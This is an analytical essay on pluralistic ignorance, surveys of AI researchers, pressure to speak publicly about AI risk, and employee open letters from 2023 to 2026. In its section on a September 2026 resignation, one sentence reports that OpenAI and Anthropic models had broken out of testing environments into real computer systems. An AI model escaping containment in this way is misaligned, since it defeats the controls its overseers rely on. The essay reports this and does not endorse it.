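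The letter worked by making it more embarrassing not to vote, and people didn't need to learn that anyone agreed with them. This supports Yudkowsky's view that people give more when others in the room can hear their pledges, though nobody at a synagogue appeal reads out the names of those who stay silent. It also shows a drawback of using pressure, since some of the additional voters presumably went to the polls to avoid looking bad. If a company's staff circulated a list of colleagues who hadn't signed a letter, they would probably collect more signatures, but each signature would be weaker evidence of what the signer thought.

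News of high turnout doesn't seem to discourage voters as it discouraged the Hong Kong marchers. In telephone experiments that Gerber and Todd Rogers published in 2009, people told that turnout would be high were more likely to say they would vote than people told it would be low. They may have thought of voting as something a normal citizen does rather than as a way to change the result. But the experiments measured only whether people intended to vote.

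### Petitions with a head start

In 2014, Arnout van de Rijt and colleagues tested whether early signatures attract later ones by adding a dozen signatures to a randomly chosen half of 200 new petitions on the website Change.org. They chose at random because popular petitions may keep growing just because they are better. The petitions they helped were more likely to attract further signatures. They did the same with donations to 200 unfunded projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, where 70% of the projects they helped went on to receive money from someone else, compared with 39% of the others. Larger gifts didn't bring proportionally larger gains.

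The researchers assigned the early signatures at random, so they were not evidence of a petition's quality. People who signed because of them were following an uninformative signal, as in a cascade. This gives some support to the critic of Shapira's statement, who expected names on a list to attract more names. But the later signers may have already agreed with the petitions, or the website may have shown the growing petitions to more people.

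In a 2011 experiment by Helen Margetts and colleagues, people were more willing to sign a petition when they saw that more than a million others had signed, while smaller numbers made little difference. A few hundred names may not look like much on a national petition, but they would be a substantial share of the staff at a company with a few thousand employees.

### What people think about AI, and what they think others think

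The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 51% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 15% of the AI experts it surveyed. But similar shares of the public (58%) and the experts (56%) worried that the government wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, and few people would object to waiting until something is safe, so that figure probably overstates support for an actual ban.

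AI researchers disagree widely about the risk of catastrophe from AI. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023, and between 38% and 51%, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. In Severin Field's smaller survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Both surveys took place before 2026, and opinions may have changed since.

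The surveys above record only what people think themselves, so they can't show that people who want to slow AI down are already a majority without knowing it, as those people sometimes argue. The same is true of the 2023 German government survey that Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analyse in *Understanding support for AI regulation*. In the questions they analyse, 1,506 people said whether they feared AI would become uncontrollable, whether the law should restrict it, and whether they had discussed AI with friends, but not what they thought their friends believed.

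In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues asked researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced today's language models, both for their own views and for predictions of how others in the field would answer. About 36% thought that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Michael and colleagues emphasised mismatches between views and predictions about research methods, not danger. For example, only 17% agreed that making systems larger would solve practically any important problem in the field, but the average prediction was 47%. Researchers had apparently mistaken a vocal minority for a much larger group, as the students at Vassar had.

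The survey shows that AI researchers can misjudge each other badly, but not that they underestimate each other's fears. It also took place before ChatGPT made the risks of AI a common topic. Pluralistic ignorance about AI risk is therefore plausible, but claims that it exists go further than the evidence.

*Poll on De/Accelerating AI* (2025), a small poll on LessWrong, measured what some rationalists want. It responded to critics who had accused rationalists of wanting to speed AI up or of wanting no advanced AI at all. Readers voted to agree or disagree with possible policies, each posted as a separate comment. After three days, the policy with the strongest support was an immediate pause, provided it was global. Voters also supported making progress very slow, and pausing after a major disaster or if AI began to greatly speed up its own development. They strongly opposed a policy of never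 building artificial general intelligence.

Only about 30 people voted, and the author warned that they might not be typical. A random sample of that many forum members would have given each percentage a margin of error of about 18 points. These voters were readers who noticed the poll and cared enough to vote on a long list of policies, so the error could be much larger, and collecting more votes in the same way wouldn't remove it. The author also suspected that people were agreeing with any policy they thought was good, even if they didn't think it would be enough.

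The voters gave almost no net support to a pause by one country alone. If their answers reflect a wider view, many people who worry about AI see a pause as a coordination problem between countries, and would want their own country to pause only if the others did. Counting them simply as supporters of a pause would leave out that condition.

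## Pressure on AI researchers to speak publicly

Anonymous surveys show that many AI researchers fear a catastrophe, but they don't identify those researchers. Several writers have argued that people with this fear should say so under their own names, especially if they work in AI policy or at the companies building the most advanced systems. Some of these writers also want the people around them to think less of anyone who has this fear but doesn't say so publicly.

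### Is keeping quiet a lie?

In 2023, the AI entrepreneur Connor Leahy and a co-author called Gabe accused many people in AI safety of lying about their beliefs. They kept meeting people who privately thought that a saner world would already have stopped work on AGI, but who publicly backed only what seemed feasible. Their main example was support for responsible scaling policies, under which a company keeps building larger models but promises to add safeguards or pause if the models become too dangerous. Leahy and Gabe said that because of this support, people often told them they were a minority even within AI safety.

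They count hiding a belief as lying if it predictably misleads people, whatever the motive. This definition is broader than preference falsification because it includes silence. They accept that people will suffer for their honesty in the short term, but think the harm would be smaller if leading organisations and the companies' safety staff all spoke up.

Commenters found the definition too broad. One pointed out that someone who never mentions taking iron supplements predictably misleads people about it, and nobody would call that a lie. But a legislator who asks for advice about AI relies on the adviser to mention the main danger. Another commenter, who had talked to people in AI policy, guessed that many of them warn about AI-designed bioweapons while worrying more about AI taking over. The commenter would call this a lie only if the policy people played down the takeover risk when asked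 directly.

A direct question may not settle what someone believes, because a person hiding their view can give the same answer as someone who is honestly unsure. When a senator asked Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, how much risk AGI posed and how soon it might matter, he said he didn't know and recommended audits and controls on computing power. One reader thought this answer misrepresented his views, while another thought it was a stretch to call it lying.

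Some of the people Leahy and Gabe criticised may also have disagreed with them. One commenter gave these rough estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe:

| What happens | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No particular policy assumed | 35% |
| The US president orders a pause on larger models in 2024 | 25% |
| A good US regulator enforces something like responsible scaling policies | 5% |
| The whole world stops AI progress, including hardware, for ten years or more | 3% |

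Someone with these estimates is very worried about AI, but can sincerely campaign for a regulator instead of a pause.

### Soares's evidence for frankness

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that frank warnings are both more honest and more effective. He thinks listeners notice a speaker's embarrassment and treat the fear as shameful too. He uses "courage" to mean saying what you believe, whatever your tone.

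He describes a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing anyone said was that future AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official said they worried much more about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years. The guests had apparently misjudged what the official was ready to hear. But the official already held this view, so the story doesn't show that frank talk changes minds.

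Soares's other evidence is the response to the book before it came out. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most of the people they reached through loose personal connections also endorsed it. Soares also reports that famous people he had no connection to rarely replied and that most people who work in AI declined to comment. Including these failures makes his account more useful than favourable quotations alone, but he had no milder book to compare this one with. Some members of Congress praised the book privately but wouldn't do so in public, so his frankness hadn't yet made them feel safe to speak.

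Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from the governor's 2024 veto of SB 1047, a California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The friend, who had helped write the bill, thought a slightly weaker version might have survived. Soares thought the bill was already too weak to be believable, because nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports. He admits the veto fits both explanations. The friend was later surprised by how many people endorsed the book, but pointed out that what worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

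One critic thought officials had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares replied that congressional staff had already been receptive when he began meeting them in the summer of 2023. But ChatGPT had already made AI a common topic by then, so his reply doesn't rule out the critic's explanation.

### What employees risk

In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Bagiński and Buteau (2025) discuss people who join AI companies to make them safer but would prefer a ban on AGI. They ask these employees to state that preference publicly, even if they keep their jobs. They see the situation as a stag hunt and compare such employees to the United States in the Cold War, which kept its nuclear weapons while making clear that it would accept a mutual reduction.

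Several employees replied to the request, revealing both hidden support for a pause and disagreement. One who works on making Anthropic's models more capable said that a global moratorium lasting decades would be better than the current situation. They also stated a participation threshold, saying they would probably quit if large fractions of people at other companies felt the same. An OpenAI employee opposed a pause and said the chance of superintelligence killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades was tiny.

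A safety researcher at Google DeepMind gave the longest reply. They thought a ban was politically unrealistic, and that a public statement would either go unnoticed or annoy the senior people they hoped to influence. They doubted that even 50 of the industry's thousands of employees would ever speak up. Soares answered that 12 respected people at one company could change what their colleagues felt able to say, though neither he nor the researcher offered data.

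The DeepMind researcher preferred quieter methods, such as circulating an internal memo. Soares agreed this was probably better for people with little public profile. He objected more to researchers who give cheerful interviews about their work without mentioning that they think the race is reckless, since listeners will conclude that the scientists have things under control. The researcher accepted that this was a real problem, but said that employees who embarrass the company may lose permission to talk to the media. Soares thought they should challenge such a rule and, if the company insisted, consider leaving and saying why.

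Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that around 2022, companies including OpenAI and DeepMind began restricting what staff could publish and post. A former OpenAI employee, who asked to remain anonymous for fear of professional retaliation, said policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering.

Researchers can fear retaliation more than the risk warrants. A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind recalled being scared of angering people enough to get fired from OpenAI, even when they hardly cared whether they stayed. The Anthropic employee who favoured a moratorium said that expressing such views inside the company carried little penalty. Supporters of speaking out add that firing someone for an honest warning would make the company look terrible. That may protect a famous researcher, but it is less reassuring to a junior one who needs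 the salary.

### Lost credibility and political division

People in AI policy also worry that one group's mistakes will damage the credibility of others. If inexperienced campaigners bring a proposal to congressional staff and make basic mistakes, the staff may dismiss a better version from an established group six months later. The commenter who had talked to people in AI policy thought this effect was real, but suspected that it also made policy workers discourage one another from saying anything unusual, which kept the range of acceptable opinion from widening.

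Warnings can also sound foolish if what they predict doesn't happen. After Anthropic staff issued warnings in September 2026, Newport recalled in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that he had heard in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain AI was months away from runaway self-improvement. A researcher who signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause came to think it was premature and that such calls could use up support needed later.

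*Safety researchers should take a public stance* has two authors, one of whom replied that experts don't have to predict when a pause will be needed. They can say that a coordinated stop would be better than a race, which doesn't become false if next year passes safely. This is a good answer for statements without dates, but it is less help to someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction within a decade. Even if that estimate is right, there is a 90% chance that the decade ends without extinction, and people may remember the warning better than the probability.

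Soares responds to the risk of political division by arguing that vague proposals already invite it. Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance attacked AI regulation for helping China or entrenching large companies, and Soares thinks they did so because nobody had presented regulation to them as a way to prevent extinction. But politicians may accept the danger and still want to race. When an interviewer asked Vance whether the government could pause AI if it were getting out of control, he said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause.

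Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that a violent attack that some opponents of AI celebrated may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a broad political movement. People in AI safety condemned the attack, and one attacker is little evidence of how most frightened people behave. Still, a warning that gives people nothing useful to do could leave some of them desperate.

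### Praise and suspicion

Bagiński and Buteau also ask communities that care about AI risk to praise people who join AI companies and speak out, and to be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who join and stay silent. They argue that a silent employee may just want an interesting, well-paid job, and that speaking out is a credible signal because it requires personal sacrifice. They would still like that sacrifice to be as small as possible, though this would weaken the signal.

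Praise and blame can change what people do even if they learn nothing about each other. In the earlier stag hunt, Ana needed to be more than 75% sure that Ben would act before she would act herself. If her friends' praise for acting adds 1 to her payoff, she needs to be only more than 50% sure. Blame for staying out that lowers her payoff by 1 has the same effect. But blame makes her worse off if she stays out, so she may drop those friends to avoid it.

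A commenter called the proposal a threat by proxy. A co-author replied that nobody is entitled to their respect, just as someone who takes all the pizza at a conference isn't entitled to avoid dirty looks. The co-author said they wanted respect to go to those who deserve it, and that producing more statements wasn't their main aim. But if employees value that respect, they have a reason to make the statement whether or not they believe it.

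Whether pressure reveals real agreement depends on how many people already agree. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers. Without outside pressure, 30% of those who favour a pause say so publicly, and nobody else does. With pressure, 90% of those who favour a pause say so, but 30% of those who disagree also say they favour one.

| Researchers who really favour a pause | Say so without pressure | Say so with pressure | Share of the pressured statements that are sincere |
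|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 18 | 66 | 82% |
| 20 | 6 | 42 | 43% |

The pressure brings the public count close to the truth when 60 researchers favour a pause, but when only 20 do, the count is more than double the real number, so most of the statements are insincere. An outsider who doesn't know how strong the pressure is would struggle to tell these cases apart. If an anonymous survey of the same staff gave a very different result from the public count, that would show that pressure from one side or the other was distorting public statements.

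One supporter of the proposal said the field was still far from pressuring people into exaggerating their views. A critic answered that this was only because the proposed norm did not exist yet. Both could be right, since for many employees, pressure from their employers to say less currently outweighs any pressure to exaggerate.

Vague wording can make people appear to agree when they don't, even without pressure. Leo, an OpenAI employee, responded to the proposal by writing that racing to superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe seemed really bad, and that he wished people could coordinate not to do it. Readers strongly approved. The proposal had asked for support for a ban, but the DeepMind researcher pointed out that someone who opposed any government ban could agree with Leo's statement. The approval therefore made the two sides look closer than they were.

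### Two camps

Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, divides people in AI safety into those who want to "race to superintelligence safely" and those who don't want to race. He says the first group thinks superintelligence is inevitable and wants its own company or country to build it first. Members of both groups signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but he thinks a 2025 statement against superintelligence separates them. He offered it to the chief executives of all the leading American AI companies, and none signed.

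Dividing people in this way makes it harder for them to avoid taking a position by voicing general concern, but not everyone fits the division. In a poll of 39 people on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, 13% wanted nobody ever to build AGI and 26% wanted some kind of pause now. Another 21% would pause after a particular event or threshold, 31% preferred other regulation, and only 5% wanted to speed AI up in a safe American company. Many of these voters don't clearly belong to either camp, though the sample was tiny and a critic noted that it included none of the movement's large donors.

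Refusing to sign is also ambiguous. According to Tegmark, an employee of a leading company said he would have signed if he hadn't feared for his career. Tegmark therefore invited worried employees to email him a promise to sign if some number of colleagues, such as five or ten, also signed. This informal assurance contract puts much less pressure on people than sorting them by whether they have already signed.

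Holly Elmore of PauseAI US goes further and criticises people by name. In her 2026 conversation with Shapira, she said she had called the researcher Joe Carlsmith a sellout for joining Anthropic, and claimed that nobody can work there and be serious about safety. She argued that nearly all technical safety research now depends on AI companies for jobs or access to models, and that employees who own shares may hope their company wins. She compared AI to a speeding train without brakes and said she doesn't trust anyone who is reluctant to stop it. She also criticised people outside the companies who share many of her fears, including Yudkowsky and Shapira himself.

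Shapira mostly agreed with her about the danger, but he objected to her psychoanalysing people and asked whether she was damaging relationships for little benefit. Money and friendships probably influence what employees believe. That is a reason to discount their reassurances somewhat, but it can't show that any particular employee is insincere.

Elmore's standard also conflicts with that of Bagiński and Buteau, who would praise an Anthropic employee for publicly supporting a ban. Elmore objects to the job itself. If employees expect blame even after they speak out, they have less reason to speak. And if the most worried employees resign, the remaining staff will be less worried on average, as in the forum that lost its doubters.

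### A withdrawn job offer

In 2026, Richard Ngo, a researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, wrote about losing a job offer because of his public political opinions. The case did not involve warnings about AI. Resolution, an AI safety research organisation, had offered him a post. After accepting, he told them about a politics course he ran, whose topics included racial differences in IQ and what he calls anti-white racism, and they withdrew the offer.

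According to Ngo, Geoffrey Irving, one of the people he dealt with, was more concerned about Ngo's social media posts. Irving worried that academics new to the field might not want to join, and said that equally controversial left-wing posts would have led to the same decision. Ngo didn't get the impression that any particular academic had complained. If none had, the organisation acted on a guess about what other people would think, and nobody knows whether it was correct. A commenter who found some of Ngo's attitudes distasteful thought the organisation was right to worry.

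The case shows that an AI safety organisation can turn someone down for what they say in public, at least on a subject as divisive as race. It isn't much evidence about what happens to people who warn about AI, because concern about AI is a far more ordinary opinion in the field. Ngo said he wouldn't become less outspoken, but that younger and less wealthy researchers might find it harder to take such risks. If that also applies to warnings about AI, the researchers who speak publicly will be disproportionately older and wealthier, and their views may not represent those of the rest.

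### The September 2026 resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he had heard them express fear privately. Fortune (2026) reported two days later that the post had over 150 million views.

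Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares. Giving up the shares made his resignation a costly signal, which is good evidence that he meant what he said, but not that he was right. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he had also criticised. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but was concerned about what competition would push it to do later. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, summarised his complaint as being that Anthropic believed it was the only responsible company and was therefore racing to get there first.

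Two senior Anthropic researchers backed him the same night without resigning, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but wasn't clearly on track to solve the problem. Samuel Marks said that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. The first statement seems to have made it easier for them to speak. However, Soares had already mentioned Hubinger in 2025 as someone who could say such things and keep working at Anthropic, so Hubinger may not have needed encouragement.

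It is also hard to say how much of the attention was due to Coxon's resignation. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why this warning had spread when many similar ones hadn't. OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that summer that their models had broken out of testing environments into real computer systems, PBS reported. OpenAI's leaders had given their own warnings days before, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had just solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The same post might have attracted little notice a year earlier.

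The September 2026 case showed that a little-known employee's warning can get noticed, and that current staff can agree with one in public. But one case can't show how often speaking out works, because the warnings that spread are the ones people remember. To estimate that, researchers would need to follow everyone who spoke out, including those the public ignored, and compare them with similar colleagues who stayed quiet.

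Fortune complained that the post had left the public anxious and unsure what to do. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, Coxon did urge people in the industry to "call for different conditions", and said that slowing the race might take formal agreements between rival companies or a temporary ban on some advances. Unlike his resignation, these changes would require many other people to act.

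## Public statements on AI risk from 2023 to 2026

The changes Coxon called for would need many people to act together, and people who worry about AI have mostly asked for such changes in open letters. Nobody can observe what would have happened without a letter, so an outsider can only record who signed it, what they wanted and what happened next, and consider what else might have caused it.

### Three statements before 2026

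In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the businessman Elon Musk. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that the companies didn't adopt the proposal. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time. This is weak evidence that the letter influenced OpenAI, because the company had only just released GPT-4 and Altman criticised the letter in the same remarks. Musk's signature was a poor guide to his plans, since he had registered his own AI company earlier in March.

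Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published the sentence on extinction that Shapira later took as his model. The organisers said people could find it hard to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks. They wanted to open up discussion and create common knowledge of the growing number of experts and public figures who took those risks seriously. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed.

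In the forum thread *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, one commenter was heartened to see signatories who hadn't said much about AI before, such as the philosopher David Chalmers and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. The commenter had also signed the pause letter, but thought a very simple statement made it easier to build a broad coalition and keep the discussion on topic. Readers could also check a list of public figures more quickly than a list of thousands of strangers.

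The statement probably created some of the common knowledge its organisers wanted, since newspapers around the world reported it and Shapira was still citing it two years later. Its effect on policy is much less clear. The British government announced a global summit on AI safety eight days after the statement came out, but the prime minister had met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis the week before the statement, so he may already have been planning one. The signers hadn't promised to do anything, and the three companies went on training larger models.

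The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 was more demanding, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. By mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute had counted about 134,000 signatures. But none of the chief executives Tegmark approached had signed, and their companies kept building more capable systems.

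Company leaders signed a statement that required no action from them, but did not sign one that would have stopped their work. This was predictable, but it was a problem for campaigners because the people best placed to slow AI down would publicly agree only to wording that didn't commit them to doing so.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In February 2026, the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to lift its restrictions on using its AI for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that kill without human oversight. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk". His department was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI.

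Employees of those two companies responded with a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their leaders to keep refusing the same demands. The letter, quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, said the Pentagon was trying to make each company afraid that the other would give in, and added, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand."

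More than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed the open letter by the first Thursday evening. Soon afterwards it had over 450 signers, almost 400 of them from Google, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. About half were anonymous. The organisers, who said they didn't belong to any AI company or political group, checked that every signer was a current employee.

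The letter's reasoning is right only if the companies faced a coordination problem. Suppose giving in is worth 5 to a company, and refusing is worth 6 if its rival also refuses, because the Pentagon would then have to accept the limits. Refusing alone is worth nothing. A company that learns its rival will refuse should then refuse too. But if giving in is worth 8 when the rival refuses, because the company would win all the work, learning that the rival will refuse is a reason to give in. The Pentagon's strategy then works even if everyone knows the others' positions.

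The letter also showed what some employees thought, but not what their companies would do. On the Friday, Altman told staff in a memo that OpenAI would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. That night, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, Altman announced an agreement to supply OpenAI's models for the Pentagon's classified work. He said the agreement included both red lines. Critics thought it left the Pentagon free to do anything lawful, and within days OpenAI added stricter wording about surveillance of Americans. Altman admitted that the rushed deal had looked opportunistic and sloppy.

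Google took longer, but in April The Information reported that the company had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified work for any lawful purpose. Meanwhile, the government went ahead and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

The companies therefore didn't stand together as the signers had asked. The letter may have helped bring about OpenAI's stricter wording, but customers were also leaving for Anthropic, and legal experts had publicly criticised the contract. The signers had little leverage. They made up roughly 0.2% of the staff of Google's parent company and 0.5% of OpenAI's, and they hadn't said what they would do if their leaders ignored them.

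### Who signed "Pacing the Frontier"

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the second employee letter of 2026, appeared on 28 July. It warned that companies believed they were close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It argued that society might therefore need "the option to buy time", but that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

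The signers included far more powerful people than in February, such as Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Google's head of AI safety. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), whose copy of the list is also called *Pacing the Frontier*, counted 1,134 names that day. All but 18 signers worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta. The count on the letter's website soon reached 1,171, and 1,324 by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

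The companies are large, so the letter's signatories, though they number over a thousand, may be a small share of the staff. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces Andrew Trask's estimates, which compare the number of signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn. The table also includes the February letter and one from November 2023, in which OpenAI employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board, which had just dismissed Altman, reinstated him and resigned.

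| Letter | Employer | Signers | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **To OpenAI's board, November 2023** | OpenAI | About 700 | About 90% |
| **"We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026** | OpenAI | Over 50 | About 0.5% |
| | Google | Almost 400 | About 0.2% |
| **"Pacing the Frontier", July 2026** | Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| | OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| | Google | 199 | 1.9% |

The last figure is misleading. Trask divided the number of Google signatures by about 10,000, which seems to be the size of Google DeepMind's staff, but some signers work in other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. The 199 signers are about 0.1% of everyone at the parent company. About twice as many Google employees had signed the February letter, though the July one had much more prominent supporters.

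This list doesn't show what the other 90% of Anthropic's staff think. They may have disagreed, never heard about the letter or had no time to sign. As thezvi points out, the organisers seem to have focused on senior people, and a much larger share of the best-known researchers signed.

### Collecting the names

Only about 190 of the letter's 1,324 signatures, or 14%, were added in the five days after the first day, so seeing the published list can't explain most of them. But people may have influenced one another before the list was published. Bloomberg had reported that the letter was circulating, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* names two nonprofits that helped to organise it, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI.

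It isn't clear how the organisers approached people, whether those people could see who else had signed, or whether the organisers required a minimum number of signatures before publishing. If Anthropic's staff knew that Amodei had signed, for example, some may have signed just because he had.

At least 267 of the July letter's first 1,134 signers, about 24%, were anonymous, compared with roughly half in February. This is probably because the July letter was much safer to sign. Employees were asking the government for something that two of their employers already wanted, whereas in February they were telling their own leaders to refuse a government contract.

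OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Meta declined to comment and Google didn't immediately respond (Gold, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, CNN, 2026). An OpenAI employee who signed therefore took less risk than a Google employee who did, and neither gave up anything comparable to Coxon's shares.

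The endorsements weren't concessions to staff pressure, either. On 4 June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. OpenAI had called the same month for an international organisation that could slow development when needed, according to Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*.

### What became common knowledge

Some signers had the theory of public agreement in mind. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He also wanted companies to start designing those mechanisms before the government got involved.

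Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, made the stronger claim that coordination would become possible once people at the various companies, in both the US and China, could see that all the others also thought they needed to slow down. The letter couldn't show them that, because nearly all the first signers worked for four American companies and many hadn't said that anyone needed to slow down. The signers' comments, which akrolsmir also copied, vary widely.

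| Signer | Employer | View |
|---|---|---|
| David Clyde | OpenAI | Afraid of every future he can see without a negotiated slowdown soon |
| Micah Carroll | OpenAI | The world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban |
| Jeremy Hadfield | Anthropic | The current pace isn't dangerous yet, but the option to slow down is important |
| Nate Kratzer | Meta | Good outcomes are the most likely, but the risk of catastrophe is worth taking seriously |
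| Danny Sawyer | Google | Pacing would be extremely hard, and could do more harm than good without proper care |
| Dylan Moore | OpenAI | The US should keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance |

Schulman's more careful wording fits these comments. After 28 July, anyone at one of these companies could know that many senior people at the others wanted the option of slowing down and knew their rivals had seen them say so. This may be enough for people who want to start designing tools together. It helps a company decide whether to stop training a model much less, because the company still doesn't know whether its rivals would stop too.

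Some observers had evidently underestimated the support for even this much. From the letter, thezvi concluded that support was stronger than expected. Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the forecasting scenario AI 2027, became considerably more optimistic that the world would choose wisely, largely because of the letter but also because of other evidence from the previous two months. Both were already paying close attention, so their reactions don't establish that employees had misjudged one another.

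### What the narrow wording gained

The July signers didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and they used "pace" where earlier campaigners had said "pause" or "stop". They also didn't say how bad the outcome could be. In thezvi's view, each of these choices let more people sign. Someone who thinks a pause would be premature can still want the tools ready, and so can someone who doubts AI could cause human extinction.

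After the letter came out, Soares called it decent by the standards of 2024 but thought it played down the danger. He objected to the opening, which says that AI could help create a dramatically better future but that this isn't guaranteed. In his view, experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or over 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge's chance of collapsing, he argued, the authorities would close it immediately, and a joint statement about dramatically better commutes would look bad.

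Soares would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. thezvi agreed that people should be able to say this, since "may" already makes the statement cautious, but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatures. Neither of them could test that, but the organisers could have measured how many signatures the milder wording gained by trying both versions on small random groups of employees.

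The letter's wording could conceal large differences among its signers. In *The Pacing of the Frontier* (thezvi), Drake Thomas, a signer at Anthropic, puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%, and the chance of a future that falls far short of what was possible at another 30%. Thomas still thought the letter was close to the best possible for such a broad group. Coxon had also signed, six weeks before he resigned. The list of names does not distinguish either of them from signers who think the current pace is fine.

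### What it cost

Because the signers had left so much open, other people interpreted their letter in their own ways. Gold began a report for CNN by incorrectly saying that the signers had urged the government to slow AI down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signers he had talked to didn't want a pause (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). In August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, demanding that they pause development. He cited the signers' letter as a call for "a pause button".

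Sanders's use of the letter shows that it gave a politician something to cite. But signers who wanted only an emergency option may be more reluctant to sign again if they expect others to present them as supporters of an immediate pause.

The signers also disagreed about what pacing would involve. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he and most signers he knew imagined a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". A system designed for the slowdown Ball described might do almost nothing that Gao wants. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wanted companies to move more of their effort into safety research without slowing research overall. Lauren Deason of Meta supported international work on pacing, but said people would first need much more clarity about what it meant.

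Shivam points out in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* that the proposal didn't specify any mechanism. This was partly deliberate, since the signers wanted the government to help develop one, but it put off the hardest question. Barrett and Dannenberg's players could agree on a goal and still fail when they didn't know where the danger began, and the July signers hadn't agreed on a goal that definite.

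The AI Daily Brief lists several other criticisms, including that the signers were naive about China and that large companies wanted rules that would protect them from competitors. Some signers shared the concern about large companies. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted because he firmly opposes letting companies capture their regulators. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines feared that a badly designed slowdown would concentrate power, but signed because he thought a mechanism invented during a crisis would be worse.

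### Whom the signers could influence

Critics also asked why people who build AI needed Washington's help to stop building it. The signers cited competitive pressure, and Axios described their position as a classic prisoner's dilemma. Geoffrey Irving, the safety researcher involved in the decision about Ngo's job, disagreed. He thought the danger had become so great that it made no sense for anyone at a leading company to keep working on capabilities. He also thought that each person or company that stopped would make it easier for others to stop.

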